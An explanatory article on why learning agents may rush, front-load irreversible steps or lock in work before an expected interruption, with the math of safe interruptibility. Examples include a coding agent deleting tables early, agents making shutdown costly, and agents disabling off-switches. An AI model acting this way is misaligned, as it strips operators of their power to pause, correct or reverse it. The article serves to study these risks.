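# Incentives for learning agents to rush or lock in work before an expected interruption

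## What does it mean to act ahead of an expected interruption?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps. An *interruption* is an outside action that pauses, ends or overrides what an agent is doing. Many interruptions come without warning, but an agent can predict others because somebody announced them or because past experience makes them likely. These are *expected interruptions*, and an agent can change what it does before they happen. Some of those changes help the people who stop it, and others leave them with problems to fix.

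### The database at five o'clock

Suppose a company has set a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The plan is to copy the records table by table, test the copy, switch the company's website to the new database, and delete the old tables a week later, after a person has checked everything. At 4:40 p.m., the agent has copied about two thirds of the records. It knows that the operations manager will pause it at 5:00 because she said so that morning.

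The agent could spend the twenty minutes finishing the table it is on, without starting another, then saving its state and writing a note that lists which tables have moved and which command resumes the job. This is a *handover*, which means leaving work in a safe, resumable state before a stop. Whoever resumes the job in the morning then loses almost no work. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper on how to stop learning agents without spoiling what they learn, Orseau and Armstrong imagined a robot that its operators switch off for an hour at two every night. They wanted it both to accept the stop and to arrange its current tasks so that the stop did them little harm. They left the problem for future work and suspected that it might need "a completely different solution" from theirs.

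The agent could also try to finish by five by skipping the tests, which take half an hour, and processing the remaining tables without checking them. *Rushing* means choosing a faster but worse or riskier way of working because of an expected stop. An agent that skips its tests every day, whether or not it expects a stop, is careless but not rushing.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this choice with a small driving game. A car in a slow queue must move up nine slots to reach its exit before a time limit, and it is rewarded only for reaching the exit. At each move, staying in the queue moves the car up one slot half the time, with no risk. Overtaking moves it up one slot 80% of the time and causes a crash 10% of the time. Even with unlimited time, a car that always overtook would crash about two times in three. (Assuming it stays in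 place the other 10% of the time, it has an 8/9 chance of gaining each slot before crashing, and so about a 35% chance of gaining all nine.) Staying in the queue is therefore better when plenty of time is left, but when little is left, overtaking may be the only realistic way to arrive.

In the company example, deleting the old tables is the last step of the plan and a week away. An agent that expects to be interrupted at five might delete some of them now. This is *front-loading*, which means moving irreversible or valuable steps earlier so that they come before the stop. Front-loading isn't always bad. If the agent had copied the most important customer records first in case the afternoon ended early, most managers would be glad. Deletion is different because it can't be undone, and because the plan put it last to give a person a week to find mistakes.

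Now suppose the agent deletes the tables it has already copied and points the website at the new database. The records the website needs are now split between the two databases, so it works with neither. The manager can still pause the agent at five, but the website would then be down all night, so she may well let the agent continue. This is *lock-in*, which means committing resources or changing the situation so that stopping the agent has bad consequences for the person who would stop it.

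A single deletion can be both front-loading and lock-in. Front-loading means moving a step earlier in the order of work, while lock-in means increasing what would be lost by stopping. An agent could lock the company in without moving any work earlier, for example by signing a year's lease on servers for a job that needed them for a day. Neither term describes the agent's motive. At five o'clock, the manager would see the same deletion whether the agent meant to free disk space or to keep the job running.

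### Resisting the stop itself

In every version so far, the manager's pause still works at five. An agent that resists the stop interferes with the pause itself, by cancelling the scheduled command that would suspend it or revoking the manager's login. The usual research example is disabling an off-switch. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) put an agent on a small board of squares with a narrow corridor between it and its goal. One square in the corridor stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the attempt ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables the stopping mechanism, but pressing it requires a longer walk. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) group disabling an off-switch with hiding from oversight, because in both cases the agent steers towards situations where the overseer has less control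 over it.

Researchers have measured off-switch behaviour far more often than rushing, and a result about one does not apply to the other. An agent that would never touch the pause button might still skip tests whenever it expects a pause. An agent that has disabled the button no longer needs to rush, because it cannot be paused that way.

Lock-in is the closest of the four to resistance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a standard for interruptibility under which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. The agent that deleted the old tables did not tamper with any mechanism, but nobody can now reverse the deletion. The same document makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing its effects as well as halting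 it, which is hard to do once the tables are gone.

### States, rewards and policies

How a program learned partly explains why it would do any of this. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving a score. Murphy's book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the standard terms. At each step the agent is in some *state* (which tables it has copied, how many minutes remain), takes an *action*, such as copying the next table, and receives a *reward*, which is a number. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting point to an end.

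Training does not push the agent towards the largest next reward. It pushes towards the largest *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The symbol γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. So an agent that discounts has a mild reason to be quick even when nobody plans to stop it. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0.99, that is a 1% chance per step, or an expected length of about a hundred steps. The arithmetic is therefore much the same whether an agent cares less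 about later rewards or expects to be cut off.

A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy from there on. An expected interruption can change this value. For example, having two thirds of the copying done at 4:40 has a different value if the agent will work through the night than if everything ends at five. Many algorithms learn such a value for every pair of state and action, then choose the action with the highest value in the current state.

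*On-policy learning* means learning the value of the behaviour the agent is actually carrying out. *Off-policy learning* means learning the value of one way of behaving from data produced by another. Two classic algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ almost only on this point. After each action, both update their estimate of that action's value using the reward just received plus an estimate of later reward. Sarsa, which is on-policy, bases the estimate of later reward on the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is a mistake. Q-learning, which is off-policy, bases it on the best action available at that point, whether or not the agent takes it.

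Leike and colleagues show how the update rule affects an agent's behaviour in an environment without interruptions. The agent crosses a room towards a gold coin worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points, but nine in ten of its moves then become random, and it takes far longer to reach the coin. The researchers ran the same learning program with two update rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. With Q-learning, the agent drinks the whisky because it values the state after drinking as if it could then walk straight to the gold. With Sarsa, it goes round the flask because its estimates account for the random moves.

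### An overridden action or an ended attempt

Interruptions, like whisky, make what an agent does come apart from what it would have chosen. They can enter training in two ways.

In one kind of interruption, the agent goes on proposing actions, but an outside party can override them and decides which actions are taken. Langlois and Everitt model this by adding one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning. The function takes the agent's policy and the current state, and returns the probability that each action actually occurs. They call the agent's own rule the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. Orseau and Armstrong had earlier modelled interruptions in a similar way. They leave the agent's observations alone and temporarily change its behaviour, so that it looks as if the agent had decided to do something else. They wanted to keep the interruption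 from becoming part of the task, and so achieve *safe interruptibility*, the property that interruptions during learning do not, in the long run, change what the agent learns to do.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulate a drone whose learned policy proposes a rate of turn at every step. In their main experiments, a supervisor, such as a remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system, takes over at a set step, flies for ten or twenty steps and hands control back. The policy keeps proposing turns during the override, but nobody executes them, so the rewards from those steps belong to the supervisor's turns. The researchers therefore leave those steps out when they train how the agent chooses actions. Even an override that goes well can cause problems afterwards. Their standard agent,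 whose memory had filled with the supervisor's flying, was more likely to collide after it regained control.

The other way is for the environment to end the attempt. The episode is then over, the agent receives no more rewards from it, and a new episode begins. Time limits, which are very common in training, work like this. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit. Some are part of the task, as in a race scored by the distance covered before time runs out. Others serve only to give the agent more varied starting points during training, while the engineers want a policy that works indefinitely. For the second kind, Pardo and colleagues argue that the algorithm should still count an estimate of the rewards that would have come after the cutoff. Language-model agents face the same situation in a *cut-off rollout*, a training attempt that ends before the agent has finished because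 it reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

The pause at five could be described as either an override or the end of an attempt. If it is an override, the agent proposes "copy the next table" at one minute past five, the system executes "wait" instead, and the same episode continues in the morning. If it ends the attempt, the score at five is final.

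### Incentives and behaviour

An incentive to rush, in this technical sense, depends on what training rewards. Langlois and Everitt define incentives by working out which objective a learning algorithm really optimises, then asking whether getting round the overseer would raise the score on that objective. The answer can differ from what the reward numbers suggest at first glance. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) took a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft and continued training it under a supervisor with an emergency stop. In one test they attached no penalty to a stop but recorded each stop as the true end of the attempt. The policy should have stayed as it was, but because an early end cut it off from every other reward, it learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The policy was avoiding stops,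 not hurrying before them, but the result shows that the way stops are recorded can create an incentive that nobody wrote into the reward.

A trained system may or may not act on an incentive. In the driving game, the rules favour overtaking when time is short, regardless of which agent is driving. Pardo and colleagues gave one agent the remaining time as an input, and it learned to switch between queueing and overtaking as the clock ran down. Agents without that input settled on a fixed mixture of the two for each position on the road, because they could not tell how much time was left. An agent may also fail to act on an incentive because it has not learned the task well. Leike and colleagues had to tune their agents a good deal before they did well even on the visible reward, on boards no larger than ten squares by ten.

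A system might also hurry even though its training never rewarded hurrying, for instance because it learned from records of people who cut corners before deadlines. To find out whether the database agent rushes, someone has to compare its work on an afternoon with a five o'clock pause to its work on an afternoon without one.

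## Why would an agent that maximises reward hurry or commit resources before it is stopped?

If an agent collects no reward after it is stopped, stopping it takes away whatever it would have collected by continuing. An agent that can predict the stop can reduce this loss by collecting reward sooner, which gives it a reason to rush or front-load work, or by making the stop less likely, which gives it a reason to lock work in.

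### An expected stop works like impatience

Suppose that at every step there is the same probability, h, that somebody stops the agent for good. This probability is the *hazard rate*. To collect a reward that lies n steps ahead, the agent has to get through n steps without a stop, and its chance of doing so is (1 − h)ⁿ. The agent also discounts the reward by γⁿ because of the delay. On average, then, a reward r that is n steps away is worth

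(γ(1 − h))ⁿ × r

The agent's choices depend on its discount factor γ and its chance h of being stopped at each step only through the product γ(1 − h). With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.05, the product is about 0.94, so the agent makes the same choices as one that is never stopped and has a discount factor of 0.94. The sum of the weights on all future steps, a rough measure of how far ahead an agent looks, falls from 100 to about 17.

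Murphy reads the discount factor as a chance of ending, which is the same result in reverse. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show that discounting and this chance of ending give the same values for every policy, state and action. An agent trained with γ = 0.96 therefore behaves as if it had a 4% chance of ending at every step, even if nobody has ever stopped it, so seeing it hurry once is not enough to tell whether it expects to be stopped.

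Economists reached this result first. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied how people should plan their spending when they don't know how long they will live. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) describes a person in Yaari's model as weighting the benefit of spending at each age by the probability of being alive at that age. The person's discount rate is then the death rate at that age plus any impatience they would have had anyway.

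In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all, so the bird should discount the ripe berries at a rate equal to the hazard rate of the crows' arrival.

### A careful route and a quick one

Now take an agent that does not discount at all (γ = 1), so that only the prospect of a stop can make it hurry. It can do its task by a careful route, which takes 10 steps and pays 1 at the end, or by a quick and irreversible route, which takes 4 steps and pays 0.8 at the end. The value of each route depends on the hazard rate:

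| Chance of a stop at each step | Value of the careful route | Value of the quick route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.817 | 0.738 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.525 |

If the agent has no chance of being stopped, the careful route has the higher expected reward. If the chance of being stopped at each step, h, is 0.05, the quick route does. The two are equal when (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.8 × (1 − h)⁴, which simplifies to (1 − h)⁶ = 0.8 and gives h of about 0.037. The careful route takes six extra steps, and the quick route gives up 20% of the reward, so the agent takes the quick route when the chance of a stop during those six steps is above 20%.

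Discounting lowers the value of h at which the agent switches to the quick route. With γ = 0.99, it switches at about 0.027. With γ = 0.96, it takes the quick route even when h is zero and nobody ever stops it, so its haste is not a response to expected interruption.

If the agent knows when it will be stopped, its incentive to hurry depends on the timing. If the stop comes just after step 6, the careful route earns nothing and the quick route earns its full reward of 0.8. If the stop comes after step 3, neither route earns anything, so the agent has no reason to hurry. If it comes after step 10 or later, the agent has time to be careful. Announcing a stop can therefore remove the incentive to hurry as well as create it. An agent facing a hazard rate of 0.05 is stopped after 20 steps on average and takes the quick route, but it would do better on the careful route if its operators told it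 that the stop would come exactly at step 20.

The figure of 0.8 includes only what the reward counts, which may leave out much of the damage. In the database example, skipping the tests might lower the agent's score by a fifth but cause the company to lose customer records that it can't replace. The agent weighs the lower score against the chance of being stopped, without considering the lost records.

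An agent can gain from doing its most valuable work first at much lower hazard rates than it can gain from rushing. Suppose a job has two halves of five steps each, with rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent can do them in either order. Without a hazard, the order makes no difference, since the total is 1 either way. At h = 0.05, the expected reward is 0.721 if the agent does the more valuable half first and 0.651 if it does that half second. Any hazard above zero favours doing the more valuable half first, because the agent gives up nothing by changing the order. If the coding agent's reward includes points for removing the old tables and none for leaving a person a week to check the copy, any chance of being stopped gives it a reason to delete the tables early.

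### When the agent does not know the hazard rate

An agent will often have only a rough idea of how likely a stop is. Peter Sozou analysed this case in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues build on his result. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so it thinks low rates are more likely than high ones. The agent's chance of lasting t steps is then 1/(1 + kt). This *hyperbolic* curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

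With k = 0.05, the careful route is worth 1/1.5 and the quick route 0.8/1.2. Both are about 0.667, so the agent is indifferent between them. An agent certain that the rate was 0.05 would take the quick route. Uncertainty favours the careful route because the true rate may be close to zero, in which case the extra steps carry almost no risk.

The agent should also revise its estimate of the hazard rate. If nobody has stopped it for 20 steps, a high rate looks less likely, and the agent's average estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.025. For a new task, the careful route is now worth 0.8 and the quick one 0.727. An agent that reasons this way becomes more patient the longer it runs without interruption.

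Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a small game called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path number i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths give more reward but expose the agent to more risk. Each attempt has a hidden, randomly drawn hazard rate, which averaged 0.05 in the main test. By the formula above, the best paths at that average are those of 16 and 25 steps, and longer ones are worth less. Agents that discounted hyperbolically, trained without any hazard, estimated the value of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents that used a single discount factor had errors of 0.566 or more. The experiment tested how accurately agents estimate value under risk, but not whether they change how they work when they expect to be stopped.

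All these calculations assume that the agent maximises only its average reward, as in standard reinforcement learning. Bommier points out that Yaari's model similarly assumes that people are neutral towards gambles on the length of their lives, and he shows that people who dislike such gambles discount the future by more than the death rate. Risk aversion would also make the agent hurry sooner in the example of the two routes. If it maximised the average of the square root of its reward, so that a small certain reward counted for relatively more, it would switch to the quick route at h of about 0.018 instead of 0.037.

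### When the agent can change the chance of a stop

So far the hazard rate h has been the same whatever the agent did. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that discounting may not accurately represent random stops when the chance of a stop depends on the agent's situation or actions. In that case, the risk of a stop still makes the agent more impatient, but the agent can also gain by lowering h.

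An agent that maximises reward might respond to expected shutdowns by changing where it works. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing for the trip. Trips outside then earn 0.5 on average, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the boxes outside brought in first. The robot avoids the place where shutdowns happen, without hurrying or interfering with the person who shuts it down.

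An agent can make a stop less likely by locking in work, because this increases the loss that stopping would cause. Suppose an operator can see how much harm an agent will do if it continues, and the harm is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Stopping the agent also causes a loss, because it leaves work unfinished or a service offline. The operator stops the agent whenever the harm is greater than this loss. The agent gets a reward of 1 if she lets it finish its task and 0 if she doesn't.

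With a halting cost of 0.2, the operator lets the agent continue only when the harm is below 0.2, which happens 20% of the time, so the agent's expected reward is 0.2. If the agent can give up 0.1 of its reward to raise the halting cost to 0.7, for example by pointing the website at a database that only it can finish filling, the operator lets it continue 70% of the time. Its expected reward is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, three times as high. Lock-in would increase the agent's expected reward as long as the agent gave up less than 0.5 for it.

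This raises the operator's average loss from 0.18 to 0.455, where her loss in each case is the smaller of the harm and the loss from halting. In half of all cases, those where the harm lies between 0.2 and 0.7, she now lets the agent run when she would have stopped it before. She still stops it in 30% of cases. Her off-switch still works, so a test of whether the agent tampers with it would find nothing wrong.

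An agent can learn to lock in its work without anyone deliberately rewarding that behaviour. When it happens to leave the website half-moved, it is more likely to finish its task, because operators are reluctant to stop it there. Training that rewards finished tasks will reinforce whatever the agent did on those occasions, including leaving the website half-moved.

Lock-in helps the agent only if the person deciding whether to pause it considers how disruptive the pause would be. Under a firm schedule, where a manager pauses the agent at five o'clock every day regardless of the consequences, the agent gains nothing by making the pause more disruptive. It can still gain by rushing, because the pause is certain.

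### Landowners and woodpeckers

There is good evidence that people act on this kind of calculation. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners could lose the right to cut their pines if a red-cockaded woodpecker moved in, at a cost of roughly $30,000 to $200,000 for each colony of birds. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, reasoned that an owner will fell trees early if the probability of a restriction, multiplied by the income it would take away, exceeds the cost of cutting before the best time. Using data on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990, they estimated that the owner of a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of cutting it during the period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners in areas with many colonies cut about 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier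 than owners in areas with few. The estimated extra felling was between 5,090 and 15,145 acres, or at most 1.6% of the pine forest in the area that was old enough for the birds. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more inclined to cut, but Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early felling in data from the 1990s, when the government relaxed the rules. Felling also kept the birds away, so the owners were preventing the restriction as well as acting before it. The owners knew the law and kept the profits, and their behaviour is no evidence that training would produce a machine that does the same.

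### When the incentive disappears

The incentive to act before a stop depends on the agent losing reward when it is stopped, and there are several ways to prevent that loss. The most direct is to give the agent the reward it would have received if it had not been stopped. Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong with a 2015 proposal to give an agent automatic "compensatory rewards" for an interruption. If the agent on the careful route receives its full 1 even when somebody stops it at step 6, it has no reason to hurry or to make stopping more damaging. The compensation has to be exact, since an agent that received more reward for being stopped than for finishing would have a reason to get itself stopped.

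Letting the agent resume its work also reduces the incentive to hurry. If somebody pauses it after step 6 and later restarts it from the same point, the careful route still earns a reward of 1, and an agent that does not discount loses nothing. An agent that does discount may lose something, depending on whether training counts the pause as steps. With γ = 0.99, if the pause is not counted, the careful route is worth 0.904 and the quick one 0.768. If the pause counts as 60 steps, the careful route is worth only 0.495, so the agent should hurry.

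Rewarding partial work weakens the incentive but does not always remove it. Suppose the careful route gives a reward of 0.1 for each of its ten steps and the quick route gives 0.2 for each of its four. At h = 0.05 the expected reward is now 0.762 for the careful route and 0.705 for the quick one, and the agent switches only when h reaches about 0.079. But if the agent knows it will be stopped after step 6, it earns 0.6 by being careful and 0.8 by hurrying. Proportional reward removes the incentive entirely only if a hurried step earns no more than a careful one, for instance because a copied table counts only after it has passed its tests.

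Finally, the incentive disappears if the agent does not expect to be stopped. Hiding the time of the stop does not remove that expectation. In Pardo and colleagues' driving experiment, agents that could not see the clock still overtook some of the time, because they had learned from experience that attempts end. An agent that has learned that stops are common has an h above zero even if it cannot tell when the next one will come. To bring h to zero, engineers would have to train the agent without stops or use a learning algorithm that leaves them out of its value estimates. An agent with γ = 0 would also have no reason to act early, because it gives no weight to later reward.

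## Which learning algorithms are proved to ignore interruptions?

The warehouse robot had a correct reward, but it learned to prefer working indoors because people shut it down in the rain. Its estimates went wrong because the learning algorithm treated shutdowns as another fact about the outdoors. Orseau and Armstrong wanted algorithms that would still rank the two jobs as the designers did after any number of shutdowns, and they proved that at least one common algorithm already does.

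### Interrupting the agent instead of changing the task

A reinforcement-learning task includes states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. If the shutdowns are part of those probabilities, a good learner should take them into account and stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat the shutdowns as part of the agent instead of the task. During an interruption, the robot follows a different policy, called the *interruption policy*, and its actions have the same results as if the robot had chosen them, so carrying a box in from outside still earns 1.

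They describe interruptions with an *interruption scheme*, which has three parts. A function I looks at what has happened so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt now. It might return 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal from a remote control. A second number, θ (theta), sets how likely the interruption is to take effect. The interruption policy then decides what the agent does, such as stepping back from the edge or stopping all movement. If the agent's own policy would pick action a with probability π(a), and the interruption policy would pick it with probability π_INT(a), the agent actually takes it with probability

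θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

Suppose the operations manager pauses the coding agent (I = 1) and θ is 0.9. The agent then waits with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it copies the next table, as it would have without the pause.

θ is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the probability that somebody presses it. It is therefore a setting inside the agent. The proofs need the agent to ignore some presses, for example 10% of them, for a reason related to exploration.

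### Acting as if nobody will interrupt again

Safe interruptibility is defined for an agent that learns while people interrupt it, with θ rising towards 1. At each moment, the definition compares the expected return of the agent's own policy with that of the best possible policy for the task, both starting from the situation the agent has reached and with no further interruptions. The agent is *strongly* safely interruptible if the difference shrinks to zero. It is *weakly* safely interruptible if only the average of the difference over time shrinks to zero, which allows occasional lapses. Either property must hold for every possible I and every possible interruption policy, given a suitable schedule for θ.

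According to MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, the aim is for the agent to behave as though people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. The definition covers only what the agent would do if left alone, so reward lost during interruptions does not count against the agent.

An agent that ignores interruptions will sometimes earn less reward than one that plans around them. Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show why their standard does not require agents to earn the most reward.

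The example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, action a gives 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force the agent to take action b.

Without interruptions, the best policy is to always take action a. It gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

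Now suppose that interruptions take effect at least half the time. An agent that always tries to take action a still gets 1 at the first step. At the second step, it gets at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Getting the full 1 at every later step would add 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, for a total of 1.75. The true value is lower because some later steps will be interrupted too.

An agent that always takes b in the first state gets 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It never enters the second state, so nobody interrupts it.

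A learner that perfectly maximises its reward under interruptions therefore chooses b. If the interruptions stopped for good, it would keep choosing b and fall 0.2 short of the best policy at every step. Because this gap never closes, the agent is not even weakly safely interruptible. Like the robot that stays in the warehouse, it has settled for slightly worse work where no one will stop it, without disabling anything or resisting anybody.

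The best policy for the uninterrupted task is safely interruptible whatever the interruptions. So engineers could train an agent without interruptions, fix its policy, and then add a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong studied the harder case, where the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### Three updates that differ in one term

Q-learning, Sarsa and a variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa all keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, each algorithm moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards a new target. The *learning rate* α is a number between 0 and 1.

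Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a_next)]

Safe Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a_own)]

The three lines differ only in the last term. In Q-learning, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. In Sarsa, a_next is the action the agent takes next, including any action an interruption forces on it, so interruptions affect Sarsa's estimates. In Safe Sarsa, a_own is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent takes it.

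The two-state example shows how much this matters. Suppose the estimates already match the uninterrupted task. In the second state, a is then worth 2 and b is worth 1, because b pays nothing now and leaves a future worth 2 at half weight. The agent takes a in the first state and moves to the second, where an interruption forces b. The three algorithms then compute these targets for having taken a in the first state:

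| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | a, the best available | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | b, the forced one | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | a, drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

By the same estimates, taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa still rank a higher. After enough interruptions, Sarsa ranks b higher and the agent stops going to the second state. (Safe Sarsa will occasionally draw b as a random exploratory action, but those draws become rarer as training goes on.)

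When an interruption forces the agent to take b in the second state, Q-learning correctly records that b gives a reward of 0 there. It counts that loss against b, which the agent would not have chosen anyway, rather than against the decision to enter the second state.

Under the conditions described below, Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are strongly safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not even weakly safely interruptible. Sarsa's estimates converge to the values of the interrupted behaviour, so the two-state example applies directly. Langlois and Everitt later extended the result for Q-learning to any rule that changes the agent's actions, including one where a supervisor inspects the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to step in.

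Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether the same is possible for *policy-search* methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly according to the total reward it earns. Such methods may keep no step-by-step estimates, so there may be no single term to correct. Langlois and Everitt concluded that an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest total reward does adapt to interruptions, and that whether an algorithm adapts depends on the objective it ends up optimizing, not on whether it is on-policy or off-policy.

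### A stop button that sometimes has to fail

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and rewards within fixed limits. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough that the agent can always recover from bad early estimates, but fast enough that the estimates settle. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration becomes steadily rarer.

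Interruptions can prevent this exploration. If the robot were always shut down the moment it went outside, it would never find out what carrying a box is worth, so θ must stay below 1 during learning. Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that work. In one, the agent explores with probability c / log t at step t and obeys interruptions with probability 1 − c′ / log t, where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1.

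With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent obeys about 86% of the time after a thousand steps and 93% after a million, and it would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach 99%. Lowering c′ to 0.01 makes the button much more dependable, since the agent ignores only about one press in 700 after a thousand steps, but it then learns very little about what lies beyond an interruption. In the other schedule, obedience depends on how often the agent has visited a state, and with c′ = 1 it reaches 99% after 10,000 visits.

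El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules are meant for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. Real operators interrupt less often, and the agent can explore in between. Still, the theory requires that a robot working near cliffs be allowed to ignore the stop signal now and then. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

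The result also requires interruptions to override the agent's actions rather than trap it in a state, as Leike and colleagues note. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) shows what can happen otherwise. Riedl and Harrison trained a Q-learning agent on a small grid where a simulated person sometimes pressed a button to move the agent, by remote control, away from the square where it earned its reward. The agent learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to work. It was resisting a stop, not rushing, even though it used the same algorithm that Orseau and Armstrong proved safe. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm recorded the removal as an event in the environment rather than an override of the agent's action, in which case Q-learning would learn from it as it does from any other event.

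Finally, all the guarantees hold only in the limit. They say that the bias from interruptions disappears eventually, but not how long that takes.

### Why not just delete the interrupted attempts?

A simpler idea is to discard every attempt that contains an interruption and learn from the rest. The short post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* works through an example of how this can go wrong.

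The post's numbers can be applied to the database company. Suppose the coding agent can copy a table with a reliable tool, for a reward of 1/2, or with a fast tool. The fast tool finishes half the time, for a reward of 2/3, and otherwise jams, for a reward of 0. Its average reward is 1/3, so the agent should use the reliable tool. Now suppose the manager stops the agent whenever the fast tool jams, and the engineers delete those attempts from the training data. All the remaining attempts with the fast tool succeeded, so its average reward appears to be 2/3. The agent switches to it, and jams and interruptions both become more common.

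More data does not remove the bias, because the engineers keep deleting the same half of the evidence. The bias also persists if the manager steps in most of the time but not always. Deleting interrupted attempts can therefore teach an agent to take the quick and risky option, even though no interruption reduced its reward in the data it learned from.

Another approach keeps every attempt but gives more weight to those that interruptions made rare. If interruptions override an action nine times out of ten, an attempt in which the action went ahead counts ten times. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* studies this method for agents that learn from the total reward of complete attempts, and finds that it can fail even if every possible sequence of events happens infinitely often.

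In his counterexample, an attempt ends with −1 or −3. Without interruptions the two are equally likely, so the correct value is −2. Interruptions force the −3 ending more and more often. By the thousandth attempt, the −1 ending is so rare that a single occurrence gets a weight of nearly 7,000, which moves the weighted average from near −3 to near −1. These jumps never stop, so the estimate never settles on −2. The method does work if the probability of interruption stays below some fixed limit under 1, or if it rises as slowly as 1 − 1/log n, where n is the number of the attempt.

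### Several agents learning at once

Making each agent safely interruptible on its own is not enough when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front of Bob's. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes the wheel and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him because he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore earn more reward by tailgating.

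This is a clear case of lock-in. Adam's brake works and nobody has interfered with it, but using it has become dangerous, so he can't safely slow down on an icy road. It is also hard to prevent this by changing how each car treats its own interruptions, because nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, which responds to Adam's braking as it would to any other traffic.

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and their learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that agents end up behaving optimally. Their property, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, requires that the agents still explore everything as obedience rises towards 1. It also requires that the probabilities for the next update not depend on θ, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action taken.

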